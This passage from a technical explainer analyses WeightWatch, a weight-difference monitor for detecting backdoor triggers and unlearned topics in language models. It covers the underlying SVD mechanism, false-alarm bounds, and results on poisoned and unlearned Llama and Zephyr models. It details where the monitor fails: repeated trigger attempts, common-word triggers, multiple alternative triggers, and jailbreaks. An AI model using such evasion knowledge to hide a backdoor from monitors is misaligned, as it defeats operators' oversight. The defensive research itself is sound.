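This is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one and its SVD has a single term. The right singular vector v is x scaled to length 1, and the left singular vector u points along the summed gradients, with the sign that reduces the loss. An auditor who has only ΔM can therefore find both what the matrix received during training (v) and how training changed its response (u).

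Real training differs from this picture. Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which divides each entry of the update by a running measure of that entry's past gradients. For one fixed input, the result is still essentially rank one, but the magnitude of each x_j cancels, so the right singular vector contains the signs of x instead of x itself. A harder problem is that x is the vector at one token position, and even a single prompt has many positions.

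With many training examples, plain gradient descent gives ΔW as a sum of terms −ηgxᵀ, one for every token position in every step. Suppose the triggered examples share a component in x, because they all contain BadMagic, and a component in g, because they all push the model towards compliance. The shared part of the sum then grows in proportion to the number of terms. The unshared parts partly cancel, and if they are independent they grow only with the square root of that number, so with 100 terms the shared part would be ten times larger relative to the unshared parts than with one. Backdoor training also produces larger gradients when the trained answers contradict what the base model would have said, whereas ordinary examples produce small gradients because the model already answers ordinary questions well.

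This account works best for a backdoor added to a model that otherwise changed little. If the same fine-tuning also turned a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, many other learned behaviors would produce large and consistent gradients, which could push the backdoor out of the top 20. Triggers that take many different forms would also be harder to find, because their inputs have less in common.

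### Earlier evidence from safety training

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found such selectivity in models where nobody was hiding anything. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and text counted as unsafe, then fine-tuned the models to answer those combinations with a single null token. They compared three fine-tuning methods, including a form of unlearning.

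They then took the SVD of the weight difference in a late MLP layer and computed σᵢ(vᵢ·x) for safe and unsafe inputs x. Unsafe inputs produced large values on a few of the strongest components, while safe inputs produced values close to zero. The contrast was sharper with stronger fine-tuning methods and larger learning rates. A harmless rule such as "refuse this kind of request" had left a few directions that responded mainly to the requests it covered, and one would hope that a backdoor does the same with its trigger.

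Zhong and Raghunathan build on this result, but it supports only half of their method. Jain and colleagues examined the first matrix of the MLP, which reads from the residual stream, whereas WeightWatch uses the matrices that write to it. They also measured matches with v. A selective match shows that the change responds to the right inputs, but not that the resulting shift along u will be visible among everything else in the stream.

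Jain and colleagues found that the left singular vectors of the safety update were nearly orthogonal to the original matrix's output directions. If writer matrices behave the same way, fine-tuning adds new output directions to the layer. Ordinary prompts then have small cosines with these directions, and a trigger is easy to see. However, *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) finds that full fine-tuning mainly enlarges a weight matrix's top singular values and leaves the rest largely intact. Enlarging an existing component changes the matrix by a multiple of the same uvᵀ. The top directions of ΔW would then be ones the model uses all the time, so their normal ranges would be wide and a trigger would be harder to see.

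The two findings may describe different kinds of training. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a comparison model on ordinary instruction following, and its update overlapped much more with the original matrix's output directions than the safety updates did. Backdoor training resembles safety training because both teach the model an unusual response to a narrow set of inputs. But this is an argument by analogy, and it needs to be tested with experiments on backdoored models.

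The same study indicates that a weight-based monitor should not be expected to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks barely engaged the weight difference, and that the model processed them much as it processed safe inputs. Jailbreaks avoid what fine-tuning added, whereas WeightWatch looks for prompts that use it, such as those containing backdoor triggers. A prompt can therefore be harmful even if WeightWatch does not flag it.

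### What task arithmetic adds

Model-editing experiments provide another kind of evidence, because they show that changing the size of the weight difference changes the model's behaviour. Jain and colleagues replaced the original weights W with W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 and beyond increased the separation between safe and unsafe inputs. For their weakest method, raising α above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks while maintaining its performance on safe inputs.

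Task arithmetic applies this idea more widely by treating the difference between a fine-tuned and a base model as a vector that one can add to a model to strengthen a capability or subtract to weaken it. Adding the vectors for several tasks can improve performance on all of them. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite work in which researchers transferred the effects of instruction tuning by adding the weight difference to another model with the same architecture. This transfer would be unlikely to work if the difference had no usable structure. Another auditing proposal, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, keeps only the rank-one part of each difference and then questions the resulting model about its quirks.

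*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that fine-tuned behaviours don't simply add up like vectors in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Replacing the fine-tuned models with linear approximations significantly reduced accuracy after adding tasks together, so part of the effect depends on non-linear behaviour. Subtracting tasks worked better in the linear versions, though.

For a monitor, the non-linearity matters because a change in one layer alters what later layers receive. Let m_post and m_base be the vectors that reach the same writer matrix in the two models when both process the same prompt. The full difference in what they write is

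W_post·m_post − W_base·m_base = ΔW·m_post + W_base·(m_post − m_base)

The SVD of ΔW describes only the first term. The second term describes how an unchanged matrix's output differs because its input has changed. Part of a payload can come from the second term, and the matrix's ΔW won't reveal that part. WeightWatch therefore depends on at least one monitored writer matrix changing in a way that the trigger activates.

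### How often ordinary prompts set off the alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan prove an upper bound on the monitor's false positive rate, even though it raises an alarm whenever any of 1,160 cosines sets a new record. The bound requires no knowledge of how the cosines are distributed.

Suppose the monitor has calibrated on n − 1 ordinary inputs and receives one more from the same source. Consider one direction, and take each input's highest cosine over all its tokens. If the inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the n is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n. The same holds for the lowest value. The chance of leaving the range at either end is therefore at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of leaving at least one range cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which gives

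false positive rate ≤ 2t/n

The last step holds even if the directions are strongly correlated. Doubling the calibration data halves the bound.

With t = 1,160 and n = 45,000, the bound is 2,320/45,000, or about 5.2%. Using separate ranges for user and assistant tokens doubles the number of possible records, which raises the bound to about 10.3%. In the backdoor experiments, the average false-alarm rates on held-out conversations were between 0.20% and 0.70%, or 10 to 35 false alarms among 5,000 conversations. Even the highest of these averages is less than one-seventh of the smaller bound.

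Correlation between directions probably explains part of the gap. The bound counts every record separately, but a strange conversation, such as a long string of symbols, may set records in many directions and still count as one false alarm. If each flagged conversation sets seven records on average, a rate of 5.2% becomes about 0.7%.

The tolerance of 0.01 also helps, because a new cosine must beat the old record by more than that to raise an alarm. Suppose the highest cosines thin out exponentially, so that new records beat old ones by an average margin β. The tolerance then multiplies the chance of an alarm by e^(−0.01/β). For β = 0.005 this factor is about 0.14, which would by itself bring 5.2% down to 0.7%. For β = 0.02 the factor is 0.61, so the tolerance makes little difference. Zhong and Raghunathan do not measure how much each cause contributes.

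They checked how the rate falls as data accumulates, using a million conversations and Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted the measured rate alongside two reference curves, 500/n and 200/n, both lower than the smaller bound of 2,320/n. At n = 45,000, the curves give 1.1% and 0.44%, the same order of magnitude as the rates in the backdoor experiments.

The guarantee applies only while new traffic resembles the calibration traffic. If a model served casual chats during calibration and then receives contracts in Polish, the monitor may raise many false alarms. The experiments suggest that the monitor is moderately robust to such shifts. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the average false-alarm rates stayed below 0.4%. On 1,000 prompts from another collection of real chats, the rate for one of the RLHF-poisoned models reached 1.3%.

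### What happens after the first alarm

In its monitoring mode, WeightWatch rejects a flagged input and then widens the range to include it. This makes sense for ordinary traffic because it reduces false alarms. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.5% after 45,000 conversations. If it stops updating its ranges, it will raise about 5,000 false alarms over the next million ordinary prompts, compared with about 700 if it continues updating and the rate keeps falling as 1/n.

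The same rule can miss an attacker's second attempt. In the worked example, the first triggered prompt has a cosine of 0.71, which raises an alarm and becomes the new maximum. A second triggered prompt with a match of 1.9 has a cosine of 0.69 and raises no alarm in that direction. The argument that bounds false positives also limits detection here. If triggered prompts resemble each other, the k-th one sets a new record at one end of a given direction with probability at most 1/k, so about five of 100 triggered prompts would raise an alarm at that end on average. Monitoring more directions helps only if they respond to the trigger.

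Zhong and Raghunathan report the share of triggered inputs that the monitor flags "on first sight", but they don't state whether they restored the original ranges before each test prompt. The results are easiest to explain if they did. In four of the five RLHF-poisoned models, the monitor flagged all 313 triggered prompts. If the ranges had kept updating, the last of these prompts would have had at most a 1 in 313 chance of setting a record at any given end of a range, so near-certain detection would have required hundreds of directions to respond to the trigger. The published rates are therefore best read as the chance of catching an attacker's first attempt, and they give little information about later attempts.

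An operator can avoid this problem by keeping the ranges fixed until someone has reviewed the flagged prompt, and widening them only if it turns out to be ordinary. At a rate of 0.5%, a small service may have few enough alarms to review. The reviewer also has to recognise a backdoor from the prompt and answer, which is easier with a burglary request than with a chat about whales.

WeightWatch also has a steering mode, which leaves the ranges unchanged. Instead of rejecting a flagged input, it removes the activation's component along the direction that raised the alarm:

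a_steered = a − (a·u)u

Because u has length 1, the dot product of the result with u is a·u − a·u = 0. In the example, a = r + 10u becomes r, so the next layer receives nothing that the trigger added in that direction. Once WeightWatch raises an alarm on a direction, it keeps removing that direction for all later tokens of the answer, so the payload cannot return along u.

Steering is cruder than undoing the fine-tuning. If r had contained an ordinary component of 3 along u, the formula would have removed that too, leaving the stream with less of u than it would have had without the trigger. Steering also leaves in place any part of the payload that reaches later layers along directions the monitor has not flagged. The ranges used for detection also determine how often steering is applied. In one test, Zhong and Raghunathan made steering more aggressive by discarding the top and bottom 0.1%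 of calibration cosines for each direction, which raised the share of ordinary inputs flagged by the monitor from 0.94% to 8.54%.

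## What the monitor detects in backdoored models

To test WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan gathered versions of Llama 2 7B with known backdoors and sent them harmful requests that included the trigger. Each backdoor makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They report two detection rates. "Prompts flagged" is the share of triggered requests that raise an alarm before the model writes its first token, and "completions flagged" also includes alarms raised while the model is answering, when the user may already have seen part of the answer.

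### The models and the test traffic

The backdoors came from three kinds of training. Five models, trained with LoRA, came from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models. Their triggers were the word "BadMagic"; the words "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together; any one of those three words; the date phrase "Current year: 2024"; and the topic phrase "Discussing OpenAI". BackdoorLLM's original evaluation code left out the chat template, the standard formatting around each message. Zhong and Raghunathan added it, so their results may not be directly comparable with BackdoorLLM's.

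Another five models, including trojan5, came from the 2024 backdoor-finding competition. Their makers poisoned the RLHF preference data so that harmful answers were marked as preferred when the prompt contained a secret string. Each model has one such string.

Zhong and Raghunathan trained the third group themselves, using full fine-tuning and invented trigger words such as RichDuck and FloatWind. Some of these models responded to one word, some only to two words together, and some to either of two words. The researchers left out the date phrase because their first attempt produced a model that reacted to "2024" alone, which is common in ordinary chats.

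The tested backdoors are less varied than the list of triggers suggests. Every trigger is a fixed word or string, or a combination of them. Even the topic trigger is the literal phrase "Discussing OpenAI", so the test includes no backdoor like the one that makes a model bring up whales whenever the subject is classical music. Every payload is compliance with harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the monitor would detect a payload that is merely odd.

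The 50,000 calibration conversations from WildChat and UltraChat represented a service's ordinary traffic. Neighbouring WildChat conversations were often redundant, so Zhong and Raghunathan kept a random third of the WildChat conversations. This makes the false-alarm estimates more credible, because a held-out conversation that nearly repeats a calibration conversation is unlikely to set a new record. They also measured false alarms on MMLU and on LMSYS-Chat, a separate collection of real chats on which one RLHF model's rate reached 1.3%.

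### Results for LoRA and poisoned RLHF

| Training | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False alarms, held-out chats | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | BadMagic | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | 2024, BadMagic and OpenAI together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any one of 2024, BadMagic or OpenAI | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
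| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Poisoned RLHF (average of five models) | One secret string per model | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The RLHF models are the hardest test in this table because the same training run taught them both to refuse harmful requests and to stop refusing when the trigger appeared. Their weight differences therefore contain a large, legitimate change as well as the backdoor. That change could have pushed the backdoor out of the 20 directions that WeightWatch monitors in each matrix, but it evidently did not. Across the five models, the monitor missed four of 1,565 triggered prompts before the answer began. All four were in trojan1, and the monitor flagged one of them during the answer.

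The LoRA results rest on less data. Their detection rates are all multiples of 1/99, which implies 99 triggered prompts per model. If a monitor flags all 99, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% (the usual 95% upper limit when no misses occur in n trials is roughly 3/n). There is also only one LoRA model for each trigger, which is a larger source of uncertainty. Testing 99 prompts on one model can't show how much the detection rate would change if someone trained the same backdoor again.

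### The model with three alternative triggers

The third row of the table is the exception, where any one of three words was enough to activate the backdoor. WeightWatch flagged 27 of 99 prompts and 66 of 99 completions in that case. An operator who blocked every flagged prompt would have let 72 harmful requests through to the model, and a third of the triggered requests would not have been flagged at either stage.

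This contradicts the summary in the current version of *Watch the Weights*, which gives a range of 93 to 100% across nine setups. There are only nine combinations of training method and trigger, so the range should include this model and start at 67% for completions and 27% for prompts. The mistake may come from an earlier version, which gave a range of 56 to 100%. The lowest figure then came from a fully fine-tuned model type whose results later improved, and whoever updated the range may have overlooked the LoRA model, which now had the lowest figure.

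Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the calibration traffic. This fits with the fact that the monitor requires calibration data without triggers, since every calibration conversation that mentions 2024 can widen the ranges stored for this model.

The results for the other LoRA models are consistent with this. Three of them have "2024" or "OpenAI" in their triggers, yet the monitor flagged nearly all their triggered prompts. In those models, the common word activates the backdoor only as part of a particular phrase or together with BadMagic, and ordinary chats are much less likely to contain either combination than the word alone. Detection therefore seems to depend on how common the complete trigger is, not just how common its words are.

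The share of prompts flagged also roughly matches the explanation. If the 99 test prompts were divided evenly among the three trigger words, about 33 contained BadMagic, the only rare one. A monitor that could detect only BadMagic would flag about 33 prompts, and WeightWatch flagged 27. It flagged completions at twice that rate, perhaps because it keeps separate ranges for the assistant's tokens. An ordinary question that mentions 2024 can widen the ranges for user tokens, but it usually won't make the model write a harmful answer, so the assistant ranges may stay narrow enough to detect one. Breaking down the alarms by trigger word would test both ideas.

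Zhong and Raghunathan tested their explanation by training a new LoRA model with three rare alternatives: BadMagic, DeadSecret and RichDuck. Detection rose to 52.5% for prompts and 69.7% for completions, with false alarms on only 0.26% of held-out chats. It should have risen to nearly 100% if common words were the whole problem.

With 99 prompts per model, the rise in flagged prompts from 27 to 52 is too large to be chance variation among prompts, but the rise in flagged completions from 66 to 69 could easily be chance. The replication supports the explanation for some of the missed prompts, but the monitor still misses nearly a third of triggered requests when no trigger word is common. The improvement in prompts may also have another cause, because the replication was a separate training run. Zhong and Raghunathan did not know how many devices the original run had used, so they had to guess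 its batch size (the number of examples in each training step).

Having several triggers may in itself make a backdoor harder to detect. In the idealised picture of training, a backdoor produces a strong direction because all its examples share an input component. With three unrelated trigger words, each word's component appears in only a third of the examples, so its effect may be weaker and more likely to fall within the normal range.

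The monitor's limit of 20 directions per matrix is a less likely cause of missed backdoors. Most LoRA updates in practice have rank 20 or less, so the limit excludes none of their directions. A backdoor missed in such an update must either produce values along the monitored directions that also occur in ordinary traffic, or work mainly through changes that WeightWatch does not monitor, such as those to the reader matrices.

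### Full fine-tuning before and after new training data

The results for full fine-tuning changed the most between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, WeightWatch did clearly worse on these models than on the LoRA models. The table gives those earlier results, averaged over several saved checkpoints. The last column is a new average that includes only checkpoints from step 300 onwards, for reasons explained below.

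| Trigger (earlier version) | Checkpoints | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | Completions flagged, step 300 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 5 | 82.1% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| Two words together | 15 | 37.5% | 56.4% | 72.2% |
| Either of two words | 15 | 46.9% | 72.6% | 79.9% |

For the current version, Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated the training data, and the fully fine-tuned models then gave results much like the rest. All of them score 93% or above in the paper's summary, compared with 56% for the worst group in the earlier version. False alarms on held-out chats also fell, from an average of about 1% for the fully fine-tuned groups in the earlier version to an average of no more than 0.70% for any group in the current one.

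The monitor's design stayed the same, so the earlier results reflect how the researchers built their test models as much as they reflect the monitor. The set of results that better predicts performance on someone else's backdoor is the one whose training data is closer to what that person would use, and nobody knows in advance which one that is.

The earlier recipe is an example of how construction can matter. Zhong and Raghunathan used 313 harmful and 313 ordinary prompts, each with and without the trigger, for a total of 1,252 training examples. The answers came from Gemma 3 4B, which belongs to a different family from Llama 2, and from a version of Gemma with its refusals removed. Every example therefore taught Llama 2 to write like another model, besides anything it taught about the trigger. Because this change of style affects every answer, it could produce strong directions of its own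 and leave less room for the backdoor among the top 20. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this explanation, but it follows from their account of why backdoors should leave strong directions.

For the models whose trigger required two words together, half of the untriggered prompts contained one of the words, to teach the model not to react to either word alone. This could also make the backdoor harder to detect. Each word appeared in training with both compliant and normal answers, so the matrices that respond to a single word received conflicting signals. The model had to detect the combination, perhaps in later layers. But the monitor perfectly detected the LoRA model that required three words together, so combined triggers are not always hard to detect.

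The choice of checkpoints also lowered the earlier averages. Zhong and Raghunathan saved each model at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and they note that the backdoors took hold around step 250. The trigger therefore probably did not work reliably in the first two checkpoints of each model, and missing a trigger that has no effect should not count as a failure. Without those checkpoints, the average for completions rises from 56% to 72% when the trigger requires both words, and from 73% to 80% when either word is enough. This explains part of the gap between the earlier results and 100%, but a large part remains.

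Detection could vary widely between checkpoints of the same run. In the run where RichDuck and SadCrown had to appear together to trigger the backdoor, the monitor flagged 79% of completions at step 300, 17% at step 400 and 41% at step 500. In another run, where either BadMagic or DeadSecret was enough, the rates at the same steps were 99%, 40% and 90%. The data, trigger and starting model were the same within each run, so consecutive checkpoints differed only by 100 steps of training.

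Even with a single trigger word, the easiest case, the share of prompts the monitor flagged fell from 100% at step 400 to 31% at step 500. It still flagged 93% of completions at step 500, so more training had not hidden the backdoor, but most alarms came only after the model had started answering.

These swings are a reason for caution about the LoRA results, which come from one checkpoint per trigger. LoRA may well be more stable, since its low rank concentrates the change in a few directions, and Zhong and Raghunathan found LoRA the easier case in their earlier version. Still, testing a series of LoRA checkpoints from several runs would give better evidence than a perfect score on one model.

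The earlier version also gave a median detection rate of 99.8% across the nine setups. That figure was correct, but it doesn't show that three of the setups had rates below 75%, because a median does not depend on how low the lowest results are.

Later papers have begun to cite these results, but often only those from the paper's earlier version. Khilar gives the detection rate as 56 to 100% of backdoor prompts, but that was the earlier version's range for completions, and its range for prompts began at 27%. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same matrices and singular vectors as WeightWatch, but translate the vectors into words instead of monitoring activations along them. Neither paper provides an independent measurement of the monitor's detection rate, so the figures here depend on tests by its designers.

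### Comparison with two other detectors

Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with two other detectors on the five RLHF models. They set the other detectors' thresholds to allow false alarms on 2% of calibration prompts. WeightWatch's false-alarm rate on held-out chats was between 0.50% and 0.84%, so the other detectors were allowed somewhat more false alarms.

| Model | WeightWatch | Norm of activation difference | BEAT |
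|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 0% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 11.5% | 1% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 51.8% | 0% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 19.8% | 17% |

BEAT (Yi et al., 2025) is a black-box detector, which uses only the model's outputs. It relies on this kind of trigger working on any harmful request. The detector appends the input being checked to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model stops refusing, the input probably contains a trigger. This method needs neither the weights nor a base model, so an operator could use it on a model available only through an online service.

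Innocent text can also stop a refusal. Zhong and Raghunathan give the example of a prompt that asks for a summary of the passage above. When this prompt follows a harmful request, the model treats the request as the passage and writes a harmless summary instead of refusing. BEAT measures whether the refusal disappears, so it can falsely flag the summary prompt as containing a trigger.

This can reduce the detection rate to zero even if BEAT gives every trigger a high score. Suppose that 5% of ordinary prompts stop the refusal at least as completely as a trigger does. To keep false alarms at 2%, the operator has to set the threshold above the scores of more than half of those prompts, and therefore above the triggers' scores. A detector that flagged 2% of inputs at random would have found about 2% of the triggers, so BEAT did worse than chance at this setting on four of the five models.

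The result depends heavily on which ordinary prompts are used to measure false alarms. BEAT's developers had obtained much better results with 100 short prompts from UltraChat. The WildChat and UltraChat mixture is a more realistic test for a public chatbot because it includes jailbreaks and instructions about earlier text, both of which can stop a refusal without any backdoor. BEAT might be much more useful than the table suggests for a service that receives only short, self-contained questions.

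The other alternative uses both checkpoints, as WeightWatch does, but reduces the difference between them to a single number. It runs the same prompt p through both models, takes the activation at a middle layer just before the answer begins, and computes the length of the difference:

d(p) = |a_post(p) − a_base(p)|

The monitor raises an alarm if a prompt's d(p) is more than 0.01 above the 98th percentile of the values from 5,000 WildChat prompts. This is reasonable because a trigger that activates something learned in fine-tuning should make the two models differ more. Judging by the triggered prompts alone, the monitor worked well on trojan1 and trojan2.

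But safety training drives the models apart too. When the RLHF model refuses a harmful request without a trigger, it is also using something it learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore applied the same test to the harmful prompts without the trigger:

| Model | Flagged with the trigger | Flagged without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| trojan2 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
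| trojan3 | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| trojan4 | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| trojan5 | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In the last three models, the detector flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it. Its false-alarm rate on calibration prompts was still below 2% for every model, which looked acceptable because most of those prompts were harmless.

A length cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores direction. Suppose that safety training shifts the activation by 8 units on an ordinary harmful request, and that with the trigger the total shift is 5 units in another direction. With a threshold of 6, the detector flags the refusal and misses the backdoor. For any set of directions uᵢ at right angles that spans the whole space, the squared length of a difference δ is

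|δ|² = Σᵢ (uᵢ·δ)²

so every cause of the shift goes into the same sum. WeightWatch keeps its directions separate. If ordinary traffic never produces more than 1 unit along the trigger's direction, a value of 5 there stands out, however large the values along the refusal direction usually are. WildChat also contains harmful requests, so calibration can stretch the range along the refusal direction without affecting the range along the trigger's.

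The comparison does not completely isolate this advantage, because the length-based detector checks one token at one layer, while WeightWatch checks every token at 29 layers and so has many more chances to find the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan chose these limits to keep the length-based detector reasonable. They avoided late layers, where differences mostly reflect the next word, and did not use every token, because a few tokens have extremely large activations that would dominate the result. A version that used several layers might do better, but it would still add together the effects of safety training and poisoning at each layer.

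Comparing the model's outputs led to a similar problem. Zhong and Raghunathan used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer across groups of prompts. Triggered harmful prompts were much closer to harmless prompts than untriggered harmful prompts were. The model usually began refusals with "Sorry" and often began answers to harmless and triggered prompts with "Sure". The backdoor makes these models respond to harmful requests as helpfully as they normally respond to harmless ones, so a detector that looks for unusual first words would tend to flag the refusals.

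## What the monitor detects in models with unlearned topics

An unlearned topic has no fixed wording, unlike a trigger such as BadMagic, so a monitor has to respond to a whole subject. Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three published models. Developers had tried to remove Harry Potter from one, hazardous biology and cybersecurity from another, and harmful content in general from the third. They used three different methods, which should leave different traces in the weights.

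### Three ways to make a model forget

The Harry Potter model is a version of Llama 2 7B. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted it to continue a passage from the books as a model never trained on them would. Penalising correct predictions alone did not work, because most words in a novel can be predicted from general knowledge of English. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is".

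They built replacement targets instead. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, then compared the scores (logits) that the two versions gave to each possible next token:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Tokens whose scores rise with extra training on the books are probably specific to the books, and the formula lowers those scores. GPT-4 also compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 terms with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. The model's predictions for a passage with these substitutes helped form the training targets for the original passage. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to continue a passage containing "Hogwarts" as if it had mentioned some other school. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to practically zero.

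RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains activations instead of predicted words. It grew out of work on WMDP, a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. An early version of the method pushed activations on hazardous text towards those of a model that had been told it was a novice. RMU uses a random target, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines as a vector u of length 1 multiplied by a constant c. With a(x) for the activation at a chosen layer, the two parts of the loss are

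forget loss = |a_post(x) − c·u|² on hazardous text, and retain loss = |a_post(x) − a_base(x)|² on ordinary text.

The developer draws u once and keeps it fixed, so the model learns to produce the same meaningless vector whenever a hazardous subject comes up. The tested model is a version of Zephyr 7B.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes circuit breakers, which use a related technique called representation rerouting. Training turns the activations for harmful text away from their direction in the original model and keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Unlike RMU, it doesn't move the activations for harmful text toward a fixed target. The tested model is a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct.

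### What each method should leave in the weights

RMU should suit WeightWatch best. The gradient of its forget loss with respect to the activation is 2(a_post(x) − c·u). If c·u is much longer than the usual activation, this is close to −2c·u for every hazardous token at the start of training. The earlier argument about training on a fixed input then works from the output side. The inputs x₁, x₂ and so on may differ, but the gradients all point the same way, so

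ΔW ≈ 2ηc · u(x₁ + x₂ + …)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, and its left singular vector is u, the direction that floods the residual stream on hazardous text.

The change should also be confined to a few matrices. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update the layer where they computed the loss and the two before it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) reports that the RMU code changes only the MLP output matrices and, for Zephyr, computes the loss after layer 7. So only the down-projections of layers 5, 6 and 7 should change. ΔW is zero for every other matrix, and the singular vectors of a zero matrix are arbitrary. If the released model follows this recipe, at most 60 of WeightWatch's 1,160 directions carry any information about what it unlearned.

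Arditi and Chughtai note that the model has two junk directions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. Each is an independent random vector with entries between 0 and 1, so the two are far from perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, so the SVD will return blends of the two, and a single biology question could set off two directions in the same matrix. In one example from Zhong and Raghunathan, a biology question triggered the second- and third-strongest directions of layer 6 and a weaker one in layer 5, which is consistent with this explanation.

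The Harry Potter training should leave a more diffuse trace. Each replaced name pushes the model towards a different word, so the gradients have less in common on the output side. They still share the books' vocabulary as input and a general push away from book-specific continuations. The result should be many moderate changes across the layers, which might be enough for detection but hard to undo by removing a few directions.

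The circuit-breaker loss does not specify where the activations should move. But Zou and colleagues found that the activations often became much longer once a circuit breaker took effect, even though training did not control their length. A range monitor is designed to detect a large new component in a direction that is rarely active on ordinary text.

### Detection with the topic removed from calibration

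| Model | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False alarms, held-out chats | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| RMU | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit breaker | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The circuit-breaker result matches the prediction, and the Harry Potter result is better than the mechanism would suggest. The monitor did far worse than it did on these two with the method that should have been the easiest to detect.

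The Harry Potter test used 100 questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the true rate behind the 91% result could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. The instructions to Gemini required every question to be recognisable as Harry Potter out of context. The test therefore covers explicit references to the books but provides little evidence about indirect ones, such as a mention of a scar on a boy's forehead.

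For calibration, Zhong and Raghunathan used only UltraChat and had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations about the unlearned subject, which left about 30,000 per model. They set the ranges from 27,000 of these, compared with 45,000 in the backdoor tests, so the bound on false alarms is two thirds higher. This accounts for some of the Harry Potter model's 1.79%, the highest rate in the table. The filter may account for more, because it was instructed to keep general material about wizards and potions, and the model may also react to that. Some of the roughly 54 false alarms could also be correct detections of Harry Potter chats that the filter missed, which could be checked by reading them.

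Filtering also means that some alarms might come from novelty alone, because once Harry Potter is missing from the calibration data, a question about Hogwarts is new to the monitor whatever the model has unlearned. The low rate on MMLU is reassuring, since exam questions are also unlike chats, but a closer control would be to ask the circuit-breaker model the same Harry Potter questions after removing Harry Potter from its calibration data. If few of them raised an alarm there, the 91% would clearly reflect the unlearning.

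For the RMU and circuit-breaker models, the researchers also skipped the calibration step in which the model writes its own completions. Both models sometimes produce nonsense on the unlearned subject, and including it in the calibration data would have widened the ranges for the assistant's tokens.

### Real traffic and the most extreme transcripts

An operator who does not know the unlearned topic cannot filter it out of the calibration data. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 mentions Harry Potter. A calibration set of 45,000 conversations then contains about 45 that do, and these set the limits in any direction that responds to the books. A new Harry Potter question drawn from the same distribution has only a 1 in 46 chance, or about 2%, of exceeding all 45 in such a direction. Many responsive directions would raise the overall chance, but the monitor would probably still do much worse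 than in the filtered test.

An auditor would want to read the conversations that spoil the ranges. For each direction, WeightWatch can keep the transcripts that produced the highest and lowest cosines. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with the same mix of 50,000 chats as in the backdoor tests, without filtering them, then counted how many of the extreme transcripts contained certain words.

| Word in the transcript | Harry Potter model | RMU model | Circuit-breaker model |
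|---|---|---|---|
| "harry potter" | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| "hogwarts" | 72 | 4 | 2 |
| "virus" | 11 | 30 | 18 |
| "covid" | 13 | 31 | 14 |
| "vulnerabilit" | 16 | 18 | 33 |

The published percentages imply about 5,120 extreme transcripts per model. Harry Potter appears in only 1.8% of those from the first model, but that is more than 20 times the rate in the other two. An auditor comparing the three sets of transcripts would have a good chance of noticing the difference. The researchers already knew which words to count, but an auditor who didn't would have to look for any term that is unusually common in one model's set.

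The RMU counts are less striking, perhaps because most of the list is noise. If RMU changed only three matrices, just 240 of the 5,120 transcripts come from directions that reflect those changes, and the rest come from arbitrary directions. An auditor could improve the list with no downside by skipping every matrix whose ΔW is zero.

In one transcript, a user asked the Harry Potter model for a story about Hermione Granger, and the model sent her to the "Hogwarts School of Magiccraft". In another, the RMU model responded to a news article about West Nile virus with a string of unrelated words and Greek letters. In the circuit-breaker model's transcript, a user asked in Ukrainian how to improve their online security habits, and the answer became nonsense after a few words. The last two requests are harmless, so the audit also showed that these two models had lost some abilities their developers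 presumably wanted to keep.

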